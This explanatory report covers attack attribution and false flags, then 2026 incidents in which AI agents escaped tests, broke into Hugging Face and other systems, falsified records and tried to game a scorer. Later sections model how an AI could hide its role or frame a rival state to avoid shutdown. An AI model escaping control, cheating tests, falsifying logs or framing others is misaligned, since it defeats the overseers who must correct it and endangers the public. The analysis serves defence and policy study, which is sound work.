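In 2019 British and American intelligence agencies revealed a hacking campaign that had appeared to come from Iran. Coda Story reports that Turla, a group linked to the Russian government, allegedly used Iranian methods in attacks on 35 countries, at least 20 of them successfully. Alexander Klimburg, a cyber policy specialist, thought the disclosure would help the public understand how difficult attribution is. According to HCSS, the Hague research centre where he worked, he thought it was also meant to discourage further false flags, which could lead a state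 to retaliate against the wrong adversary.

Understanding planted evidence probably makes the public harder to fool, but also gives it more reason to doubt a correct accusation.

Guilty governments can use doubt about who carried out an attack by claiming that someone staged it to frame them. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, Russia said that Britain had helped to stage it. Almost five years later, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine.

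A false-flag claim can work at home even if few people fully accept it. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Britain blamed the GRU, while Russian officials and broadcasters suggested that Britain might have done it. In a Levada Center poll that October, 28% of Russians blamed British intelligence and only 3% blamed Russian intelligence, but 56% said it could have been anyone. Some may have been afraid to accuse their own government, but the result suggests that the denial helped mainly by creating uncertainty.

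Accusations of false flags now follow many attacks almost immediately. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The rise of false flag conspiracy theories in moments of crises* examines such claims on X after two attacks in the United States in 2025. In the second attack, an Egyptian man in Colorado threw firebombs at people marching for Israeli hostages. The ten most popular posts calling it a false flag received more than three million views within 24 hours. Some users called the attacker an Israeli agent and said the aim was to rally support for a war against Iran. View counts don't measure how many people believed these claims.

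Surveys suggest that suspicion of this kind can become widespread. In a 2006 poll by Scripps Howard and Ohio University, 36% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that federal officials had helped with the September 11 attacks or deliberately let them happen, because they wanted a war in the Middle East. The question combines two very different accusations. Few people seem to have told pollsters anything like this in September 2001. By 2006 the government had failed to find the weapons it had cited to justify invading Iraq, which may have made people more suspicious about the earlier attacks, but the poll can't show whether it did.

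Learning about an exposed false flag could plausibly make people doubt the next accusation, but no experiment appears to have tested this directly. Leal and Musgrave come closest, since they varied who endorsed an attribution and measured people's confidence in it, but they did not vary what respondents knew about past deceptions. A simple direct test would be to tell half the respondents about the forged traces at the Olympics, describe a new attack to everyone, and compare how sure each group is of the culprit.

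Governments have tried to expose false flags in advance, with mixed results. In February 2022, American officials warned that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. At a press briefing, an Associated Press reporter demanded evidence and compared the claim to the conspiracy theories of the broadcaster Alex Jones. The officials refused to reveal their sources. Russia invaded three weeks later, but the film never appeared. Perhaps the warning made the film useless, or perhaps Russia had dropped the idea. Such warnings are hard to prove correct because a successful one prevents the deception that would have been the best proof.

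### How often false flags succeed

Nobody can count successful false flags reliably, because the most successful ones still look like ordinary attacks by somebody else. Suppose historians knew of 20. If half of all false flags came to light, the total would be 40, but if only one in ten did, it would be 200. Historians couldn't determine from the 20 known cases which total was closer.

The known cases also came to light through unusual circumstances. Investigators questioned the people behind Mukden and Gleiwitz because Japan and Germany had lost a war, and the Soviet account of Mainila lost official support in Moscow as the Soviet system collapsed. Egypt caught the Israeli agents because one of their bombs went off early. A competent operation by a government that is still in power is much less likely to be exposed.

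Maurer said in 2017 that "we probably won't know for years" which cyberattacks were false flags, except for those that a major power had investigated fully. He added that very few states can attribute attacks with high confidence. A small country, or a company that only wants its computers working again, may accept planted evidence and never discover the mistake.

Large, violent false flags are probably rare. They require many people to keep a secret, and rumours of the Mukden plot had reached Tokyo before the explosion. Leaders who want a war can often exploit a real incident instead, as the Japanese press did with the captain's death. For many supposed false flags, the only evidence is that somebody benefited from the attack.

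Planted evidence in cyberattacks is probably much more common, because copying another group's methods takes little effort and involves few people. Most of it may only slow down an investigation. No forged trail in a cyberattack is publicly known to have led a country to retaliate against the state it was meant to frame. Such a case could remain hidden if the victim never realised its error, but the innocent state would have good reason to protest, and a serious mistaken strike would attract the kind of investigation that exposed the Olympic hackers.

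## Attacks by AI agents in 2026 and how their authors were identified

People carried out the Olympic cyberattack and planted the evidence that confused investigators. In 2026, investigators also had to trace attacks by AI agents, which are AI models that can use software tools and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. The best-documented case is a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face worked out within days that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was.

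### From break-in to culprit

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

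The public learned of the break-in on 16 July from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried it out from start to finish. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model powered the system.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal network, which nobody at first connected to the attack. The following day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. By the time they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, it had already replaced two because it knew an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face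 had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July, naming its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI identified itself as the culprit, so the public learned who was responsible eight days after the attack ended and five days after first hearing of it. Britain took 233 days to accuse Russia of NotPetya, and Russia denied responsibility.

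Each company held part of the proof. Hugging Face knew which credentials an attacker had taken, and OpenAI knew which ones its agents had. The server's name alone would have been weak evidence, since somebody might have broken into OpenAI first.

### Five days without a suspect

Hugging Face's first guesses were reasonable but wrong. It wrote of an "attacker" who might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not suggest that the agents might have escaped from another company's test.

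The press did not identify a culprit either. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (20 July 2026) that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. The article mentioned state hackers and criminals only in a general remark that they were starting to develop their own AI tools. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that it was unclear which model the attacker had used.

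Schulzke would have expected people to blame a familiar enemy, but political leaders had little reason to do so after a break-in that hurt nobody and interrupted no public service. There were also only five days for a theory to spread.

A wrong guess could still have had political consequences. Hugging Face had analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests. Axios reported in the same article that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. If no culprit had emerged, supporters of the ban could have cited the suggestion that the attacker might have used an open-weight model.

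### What OpenAI's records showed

OpenAI's records gave it reason to suspect itself much earlier. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to agents taking the same hacking test, but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down and tried to fix the problem, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

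These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Even so, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim less than two weeks after finding that its agents had taken over a server. A developer can have complete records of an attack and still not know that it was responsible if nobody has had a reason to search them.

OpenAI later let outsiders examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at the company. Two of them work for METR, which studies what AI models can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated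 with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Investigators agreed on who was responsible sooner than on the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who concluded that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see mostly what had happened on its own systems.

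Both explanations describe cheating on a test, so the disagreement hardly affects who deserves the blame. It would matter much more if one explanation described an accident and the other an act of war.

The records were also imperfect. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the investigators had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI tools they thought were often unreliable.

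OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their review was still much closer to the independent review RAND recommends than what the public usually gets from an intelligence agency, but it depended on the cooperation of the company under investigation.

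Nobody has shown that the agents tried to make another company or country look guilty. They also ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could trace them once it looked. An attack would be much harder to attribute if the AI system deliberately hid its part from its developer.

### Delays in other cases

The public or the victim waited longer in other incidents involving AI agents in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
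|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The public, on 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government, on 10 September | 84 days |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | The public, on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini model | May | The public, when Google confirmed it in September | 3 to 5 months |

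The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Australian one measures the time until the victim found out and the others measure the time until the developer spoke publicly. The last two are ranges because they start from a month rather than an exact date.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one test, an agent published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, as SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports.

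Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and published what it knew, which OpenAI could compare with its own records. The Australian government learned about the access to the portal for Medicare, part of its public health insurance system, only after somebody told it. Attribution is likely to take longer when the victim hasn't noticed the attack, but four cases are too few to establish a rule.

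The developers' records were the best evidence in these cases, so the public depended on the developers to search them and report what they found. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. They include some involving Australian government websites.

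No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not mean the agent successfully attacked anyone. But if the figures are right, the public knew about only a third of the incidents.

A long delay doesn't necessarily mean the developer had trouble identifying its agent. California alleges that when another agent escaped during training on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes but the training run continued for two more hours.

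METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Their involvement would help most when a developer finds its own agent responsible and would prefer not to disclose it.

### When people direct the AI

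In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into only a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Anthropic made its accusation public about two months after detecting the campaign in mid-September. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for them to check.

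An AI did most or all of the hacking in both the 2025 campaign and the Hugging Face break-in. People had ordered the 2025 attack, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's staff had only wanted to run a test. Evidence that an AI carried out an attack therefore does not show who wanted it.

Anthropic could examine records of how the hackers had used Claude because they had accessed it through Anthropic's service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had those records.

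This extra step can also affect support for retaliation. Suppose investigators are 95% sure which group operated an agent and, if they are right, 60% sure that a government ordered the attack. The chance that they are right about both is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. That is just below the 60% threshold that Jardine, Porter and Shandler found for public support, even though the technical evidence is very strong.

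In two cases in autumn 2026, investigators had plenty of evidence about the attack but only weak clues about who ordered it. Google announced on 16 November that Russian-speaking hackers had built AI agents that found and exploited software flaws without human help. The agents targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. They left noisy forensic traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

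RMF24's *Google alarmuje*, which draws on a Politico report, says that the hackers used Russian in their technical documentation. The language is a clue about who built the agents, but many people outside Russia speak Russian, and most Russian speakers don't work for a government. Hackers can also plant such clues, as the Olympic attack showed.

The AI company Perplexity fought off an attack by an AI agent in late October and early November. Investigators found a server with more than 10,000 of the operation's files, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The files showed that the operator wanted access to two of the newest AI models. But either criminals or spies might want that access, and the agent used open-source software that anyone can download.

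Attacks in which AI does much of the work are a growing minority of the reported total. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

| Role of the AI | Reported attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted a person | 197 | 68% |
| Semi-autonomous | 67 | 23% |
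| Ran on its own | 25 | 9% |

AI did much of the work in 79 of the 177 attacks the tracker recorded for 2026, compared with 13 of 80 for 2025 and none of 27 for 2024. The tracker counts only published reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater interest from journalists and security companies. It lists no model for 170 of the 289 attacks. Two or more independent publishers reported on only 57, so in most cases the public is relying on one organisation's account.

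### Whom the public blamed

Hugging Face quickly forgave OpenAI for the breach of its systems. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 21 July that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

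General polls suggest that Americans hold AI companies responsible and want the government to control them, but no well-known poll asked whether they blamed the model, OpenAI or the government for the Hugging Face break-in. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

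In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The break-in's effect on these opinions is hard to separate from that of other AI news. By September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but with samples of this size, a three-point change could easily be due to chance.

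People may also be angry at whoever runs the company. In May, many respondents to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) personally blamed Elon Musk for an earlier incident.

Opinion did not split sharply by party. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Engagious, a research firm, played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) concludes that a message using the Hugging Face break-in as an example worked with both. But focus groups don't represent the whole population, and the message also covered jobs, privacy and harm to children.

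Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, have both called for federal action. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes an "unlikely coalition" that wants AI companies to be legally liable for what their systems do. This may be hard under existing law, since intent and knowledge are difficult to prove when a company did not know what its agents were doing.

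This agreement is not a rally effect. OpenAI and Hugging Face are based in the United States, so the break-in did not meet Mueller's condition that the event be international. Many Americans also wanted the government to do more, which is different from approving of what it was doing. Trump favoured rapid AI development, so demands for a slowdown were partly a criticism of his policy.

The Rutgers survey could help separate the effect of an attack from the effect of naming the culprit. Researchers questioned 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so some people probably answered before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, some in the five days when nobody had publicly named a culprit, and some after OpenAI came forward. No comparison of these three groups appears to have been published. The survey also asked about AI in general, and many respondents may not have heard of the break-in.

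## How an AI that hid its part or blamed a rival would affect resistance

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system framed a country for an attack, and nobody appears to have surveyed people on how they would respond if one did. Any forecast therefore relies on experiments and cases in which the attackers were human.

To resist such an AI, a country would need enough agreement to take action that required sacrifice, and the action would have to affect the AI. If the public blamed a rival state, it might be more united than it had been in years but support action against that state, while the AI kept running.

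### What people might believe

The table gives the likely response to each belief the public could form.

| What people believe | Approval of the government | What they want done | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was an accident | Depends on how well the government handles the damage | Repairs | Small |
| One of several suspects did it | Perhaps a short rise | No agreed target | Small |
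| A rival state did it | Probably a clear rise | Punishment of the rival | Small |
| The AI's developer is to blame | Little change | Regulation and lawsuits | Possibly large |
| Their own government is to blame | A fall | New leaders | Small |

People who think a blackout was an accident have nobody to retaliate against. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, whose damage the Iranians long attributed to domestic causes. A government can still gain support after a disaster with no enemy. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, estimated that the German government's help after the Elbe flood of 2002 raised the ruling Social Democrats' vote share by about seven percentage points in the flooded areas. But a country that unites after an apparent accident spends its effort on repairs, which would hurt the AI that caused the blackout only if they happened to remove its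 access.

An AI could not count on people believing that an attack was an accident. Pischedda and colleagues suggest that angry people are too quick to rule out accidents when they have an adversary in mind. In 2008 a worm reached American military computers that held war plans. The leading theory was that a foreign intelligence agency, probably Russia's, had put it there, but Baliga and colleagues report that others thought it crude enough to have arrived by chance. People could also easily mistake an AI malfunction during a crisis for sabotage, and might then blame a rival that nobody had tried to frame.

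If several suspects remain, the public may still rally in the first days, as it does after other attacks. In September 2001, many Americans wanted war but were unsure which country to fight. The West Point cadets who read about insurgents with no known sponsor named at least four countries as the possible sponsor, and a real public would probably divide similarly once the government had to choose a target, with each party preferring its own suspect. Allies would probably send help without joining any retaliation, as NATO did for Estonia.

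Blaming a rival state would produce the strongest response. People already expect hostility from it, and its denial would have little effect. A Russian denial made no detectable difference to American support for force in the 2022 experiment, and an innocent government's denial sounds much like a guilty one's. If the rival had nuclear weapons, most people would probably support sanctions, military deployments and an end to cooperation, but not war. The rival's own citizens would hear an adversary falsely accuse their country and might rally as well.

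The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 are the closest precedent for a domestic attacker who cast suspicion on foreigners. They killed five people in the United States and contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". Some commentators suspected Iraq. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, but he had died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The United States never went to war over the letters, but when Colin Powell, the secretary of state, argued for action against Iraq at the United Nations in 2003, he held up a small vial to show how little anthrax could cause such alarm. The letters had made that danger vivid, although no sound evidence linked them to Iraq.

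An AI would gain least if people blamed its developer. They might wrongly think the company had ordered the attack or had merely been careless, but they could still demand restrictions on the right system. In 2026, Americans were already inclined to hold AI companies responsible. But this response would be slow, because lawsuits and new laws take years.

It would suit the AI much better if people blamed their own government than if they blamed a rival. In 2004, Spaniards voted out a government that many thought had misled them about who bombed Madrid's trains. A government distrusted in this way would struggle to persuade people to accept an emergency shutdown of systems they use every day.

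### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an AI has attacked a country, but the public suspects only three states: X with a probability of 0.40, Y with 0.35 and Z with 0.25. The certainty threshold is 0.50, so striking a guilty state does as much good as striking an innocent one does harm. If that good and that harm are each one unit, striking X has an expected value of 0.40 − 0.60, or −0.20. The values for Y and Z are −0.30 and −0.50, so the public doesn't support striking any of them.

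Suppose false evidence appears against X, and people think it is six times as likely to appear if X is guilty as if X is innocent. Their odds that X did it rise from 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, to 4, which is a probability of 0.80. Striking X now seems to have an expected value of 0.80 − 0.20, or +0.60, and the public supports it. But X is innocent, so the strike does one unit of harm and no good.

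The AI escapes retaliation in both versions. By hiding, it weakens the response, and by framing X, it redirects the response.

Less suspected states are harder to frame. To raise the probability of Y's guilt to 0.80, the false evidence would have to be about 7.4 times as likely if Y were guilty as if it were innocent. For Z, it would have to be about 12 times as likely. This fits a prediction from Baliga and colleagues' model that attackers will tend to imitate the most aggressive countries and those whose attacks are easiest to detect and attribute.

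People have different thresholds. If these were spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.90, about 17% of the public would support striking X before the false evidence appeared and 83% would afterwards. So some people would want to retaliate even while the attacker stayed hidden.

Hiding may also lead to the same result as framing. Fairly weak evidence would take the probability of X's guilt past the 0.50 threshold, since it need only be more than 1.5 times as likely if X is guilty as if X is innocent. Anger makes people treat weak evidence as strong, and a hint from a trusted politician might be enough. The public could then unite against X even though the AI had planted no evidence. This is a good reason to doubt that unattributed attacks always draw a weak response, but uniting against X would not help anyone resist the AI.

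### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried that a third party might start a war between the superpowers. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn called this "catalytic war". In one of his examples, India is losing a war with China and tries to get the United States to strike China and the Soviet Union.

Thomas Schelling's article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) considers accidents and mischief as possible causes of nuclear war. Schelling stressed that neither starts a war unless somebody decides to respond. The danger therefore depends on how long leaders can safely wait before deciding. They can investigate first if their missiles would survive a first strike, but may not dare to if they expect to lose them within minutes.

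Many strategists considered catalytic war unlikely, and past attempts to frame others for attacks give that view some support. The firebombs in Egypt in 1954 did not keep British troops at Suez, and South Korea did not punish North Korea for the attack on the Olympics. A provoker has to fool governments that have a strong interest in finding the truth, and it risks making enemies of both sides if they find it.

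James Johnson (2021), in *"Catalytic Nuclear War" in the Age of Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, argues that new technology makes the danger more serious. Johnson is mainly concerned with people who use AI. A terrorist group or a small state could spread convincing false information during a crisis, when leaders have little time to check it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that governments will deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Such threats could also lead governments to blame a rival for an AI's attack, because governments that had come to expect sabotage would already have a foreign suspect whenever a data centre failed.

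An AI acting for itself would have different needs from Kahn's India. A nuclear war would destroy the power stations, chip factories and data centres it depends on. But it could gain a lot from distrust, because two governments that stop sharing evidence are less likely to discover that the same AI has attacked them both. An AI with foresight would therefore have reason to prefer a lasting quarrel to a war, but it could not be sure of keeping the quarrel from becoming a war.

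### Concealment in theories of AI takeover

Writers on AI takeover have mostly discussed how an AI might hide its aims from its developers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a period of covert preparation, when an AI hides its abilities and plans because people could still stop it. It acts openly once it is strong enough.

If Bostrom is right, the public's response matters most during the period of preparation. Waiting several months for an attribution may do little harm after a single attack that has ended, but it could be disastrous if the attacker spent those months becoming harder to stop.

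In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano worries that many automated systems could fail together after society has come to rely on them, even without a single hidden plotter. He expects this to happen when society is already vulnerable for another reason, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. On that account, a quarrel between two countries over a false accusation would be dangerous even if no AI had caused it.

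*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to describing AI that plays states against each other. In its darker ending, the United States and Chinese governments give their AI systems more and more control to keep up with each other, and the systems benefit from this arms race.

These works offer arguments and imagined futures, so they can't show how likely such concealment is. There is some evidence that AI systems will deny what they have done. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave models goals that conflicted with their developers' goals. After OpenAI's o1 model acted deceptively, it kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions. The tests were artificial, and o1 is now an old model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 also falsified some of their records, but only to fool a test's scorer.

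### Demands give the sender away

An attacker that wants a concession has to give up some of its anonymity. Pischedda and colleagues point out that victims of an unclaimed attack often infer what the attacker wants from who they think it is. The same explosion would suggest one demand if people suspected Russia and another if they suspected Iran. People therefore won't think of offering anything to an AI they don't suspect.

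If an AI openly demanded more computing power or an end to shutdowns, investigators would know who stood to benefit. It could instead support a group or government whose demands happened to suit it. That would keep it hidden, but its partners might keep the gains or reveal who was helping them. The victim might also refuse the demands, just as Americans were less willing to meet Russia's demand when Russia denied the attack.

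This conflict protects people only against an AI that needs their cooperation. Pischedda and colleagues note that spying and sabotage work better when nobody knows about them. An AI that needed only to be left alone for a few months would lose nothing by staying silent. To deter people from switching it off, however, it would have to reveal itself, because they would need to know which system to leave alone.

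### Would people suspect the AI?

Most Americans already worried about AI companies' safety efforts by September 2026. A public that wary might suspect an AI early, which would change the worked example considerably.

Suppose people give a probability of 0.30 to an AI having acted alone, 0.28 to X, 0.245 to Y and 0.175 to Z. They also believe an AI could have planted the evidence against X, so they consider that evidence equally likely whether the AI or X is guilty. When the evidence appears, the probability rises to about 0.43 for X and 0.46 for the AI, and the public no longer supports striking X. An initial probability of about 0.23 for the AI would have been enough to prevent the strike.

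However, people would have to understand that the evidence might be false. If they suspected an AI but did not think it could have planted the evidence, X would still reach 0.70 and the public would support striking it.

The probability that the AI was responsible, 0.46, is also below the 0.50 threshold. But people need less certainty to isolate a computer system than to bomb a country, because they can reconnect the system if they were wrong. If wrongly isolating the AI did a third as much harm as rightly isolating it did good, the threshold would be 0.25, and the public would support isolating it.

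People who distrust AI might still fail to suspect an AI that had acted alone. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but at first wrote of an "attacker" behind the agent. People who fear AI may likewise imagine that criminals or a hostile state are directing it. They would be right in many cases, which makes an AI acting alone harder to recognise.

### "Rogue AI" as an excuse

If the public readily believes an AI can attack on its own, governments will be tempted to blame "rogue AI" for attacks they ordered. They already use armed groups in a similar way. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that a state has imperfect control over such a group, so it can say the group acted against its wishes. They also mention scholars' concern that governments will use military AI to shift blame.

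A government's claim that it didn't order an attack would be more believable if an AI agent had carried it out, because some agents have escaped their developers' control. That government might also be the only one with the records that could disprove its claim.

One response is to hold a state responsible for an attack by its AI, whether or not it intended the attack. Sukin and Hedgecock cite the Bush administration's policy of holding states responsible for armed groups that operated from their territory. Under a similar rule for AI, a state would gain little by claiming that an attack was unintended. But the rule would also punish a government that honestly reported an accident, so the government might prefer to say nothing and let its rival suspect someone else.

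It may be better to judge the claim by what the government does next. An honest government can shut the system down, let outsiders examine its records and pay for the damage, but at least the examination would be much more dangerous for a guilty one.

An angry public may not believe an explanation even when it comes with an apology and compensation. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed an outdated map, apologised, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. Protesters in Beijing threw stones at the American embassy, and many Chinese people never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

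### Acting without a culprit

Some of the most useful responses don't depend on knowing who was responsible. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days, more than seven months before Britain accused Russia. Baliga and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense banned USB drives for years after a 2008 worm, although experts disagreed about whether it was an attack.

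The decision to isolate a system depends on a different probability from the decision to retaliate. If q is the chance that the attack will continue through that system, L is the damage this would do and D is the cost of disconnecting it, isolation is worthwhile when:

q × L > D

If L is ten times D, a 10% chance is enough to break even. A government can make this decision without knowing whether a state, a criminal or an AI is responsible, and could explain it to voters without accusing anyone.

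Isolating AI systems works less well as society's dependence on them (D) grows. Disconnecting one company's AI agents for a day might be a nuisance now, but it would be much harder if hospitals, banks and power grids could no longer work without them. People also need to know which systems to disconnect, and they may not investigate if they think the failure was an accident. Governments could lower D before an attack by keeping the ability to run essential services by hand, which would help whatever caused the next failure.

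### Shared investigations

A government can reduce the risk of false blame by investigating with others before it retaliates. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people, the Netherlands, Malaysia, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine investigated the crime together. A Dutch court convicted three men in November 2022. Russia, which was not part of the joint team, rejected the verdict. South Korea's investigation of the Cheonan sinking also included foreign experts, but it failed to convince China, Russia or much of the South Korean public.

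If an AI has framed state X, the most useful partner is X itself, whose records might show that its hackers had no part in the attack. In the worked example, suppose that an innocent X could produce convincing records 90% of the time, and that a guilty X could forge them 15% of the time. An innocent X would then be six times as likely as a guilty one to produce convincing records, so such records would exactly cancel the false evidence and lower the probability of X's guilt from 0.80 back to 0.40.

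An accused state might refuse to share its records even if it were innocent, because they would reveal how its intelligence services work. The accuser has the same reason to withhold its evidence, so both might have to rely on a neutral group of experts.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are the two countries most likely to suspect each other after a serious AI attack. At a meeting in California in 2023, their leaders supported the idea of an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Talks in Switzerland the following year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and changed the subject to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, says Chinese officials naturally see any American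 proposal for limits as a trap.

Both governments became more interested in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement, quoted alongside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI incidents" instead.

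Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. After either kind of attack, the two governments could wrongly suspect each other.

By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. Bessent said in November that they were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions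 made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement includes this. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of AI talks, but neither side seems to have published a result.

The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who will answer the call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's standard would catch more problems early but could produce so many warnings that officials stopped treating them as urgent. Under Chan's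 standard, the first message might not arrive until people had died and the public in the affected country was angry.

Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent if the developer hasn't told Washington. A government can wait a long time to hear about an incident, as Australia's did with its Medicare portal.

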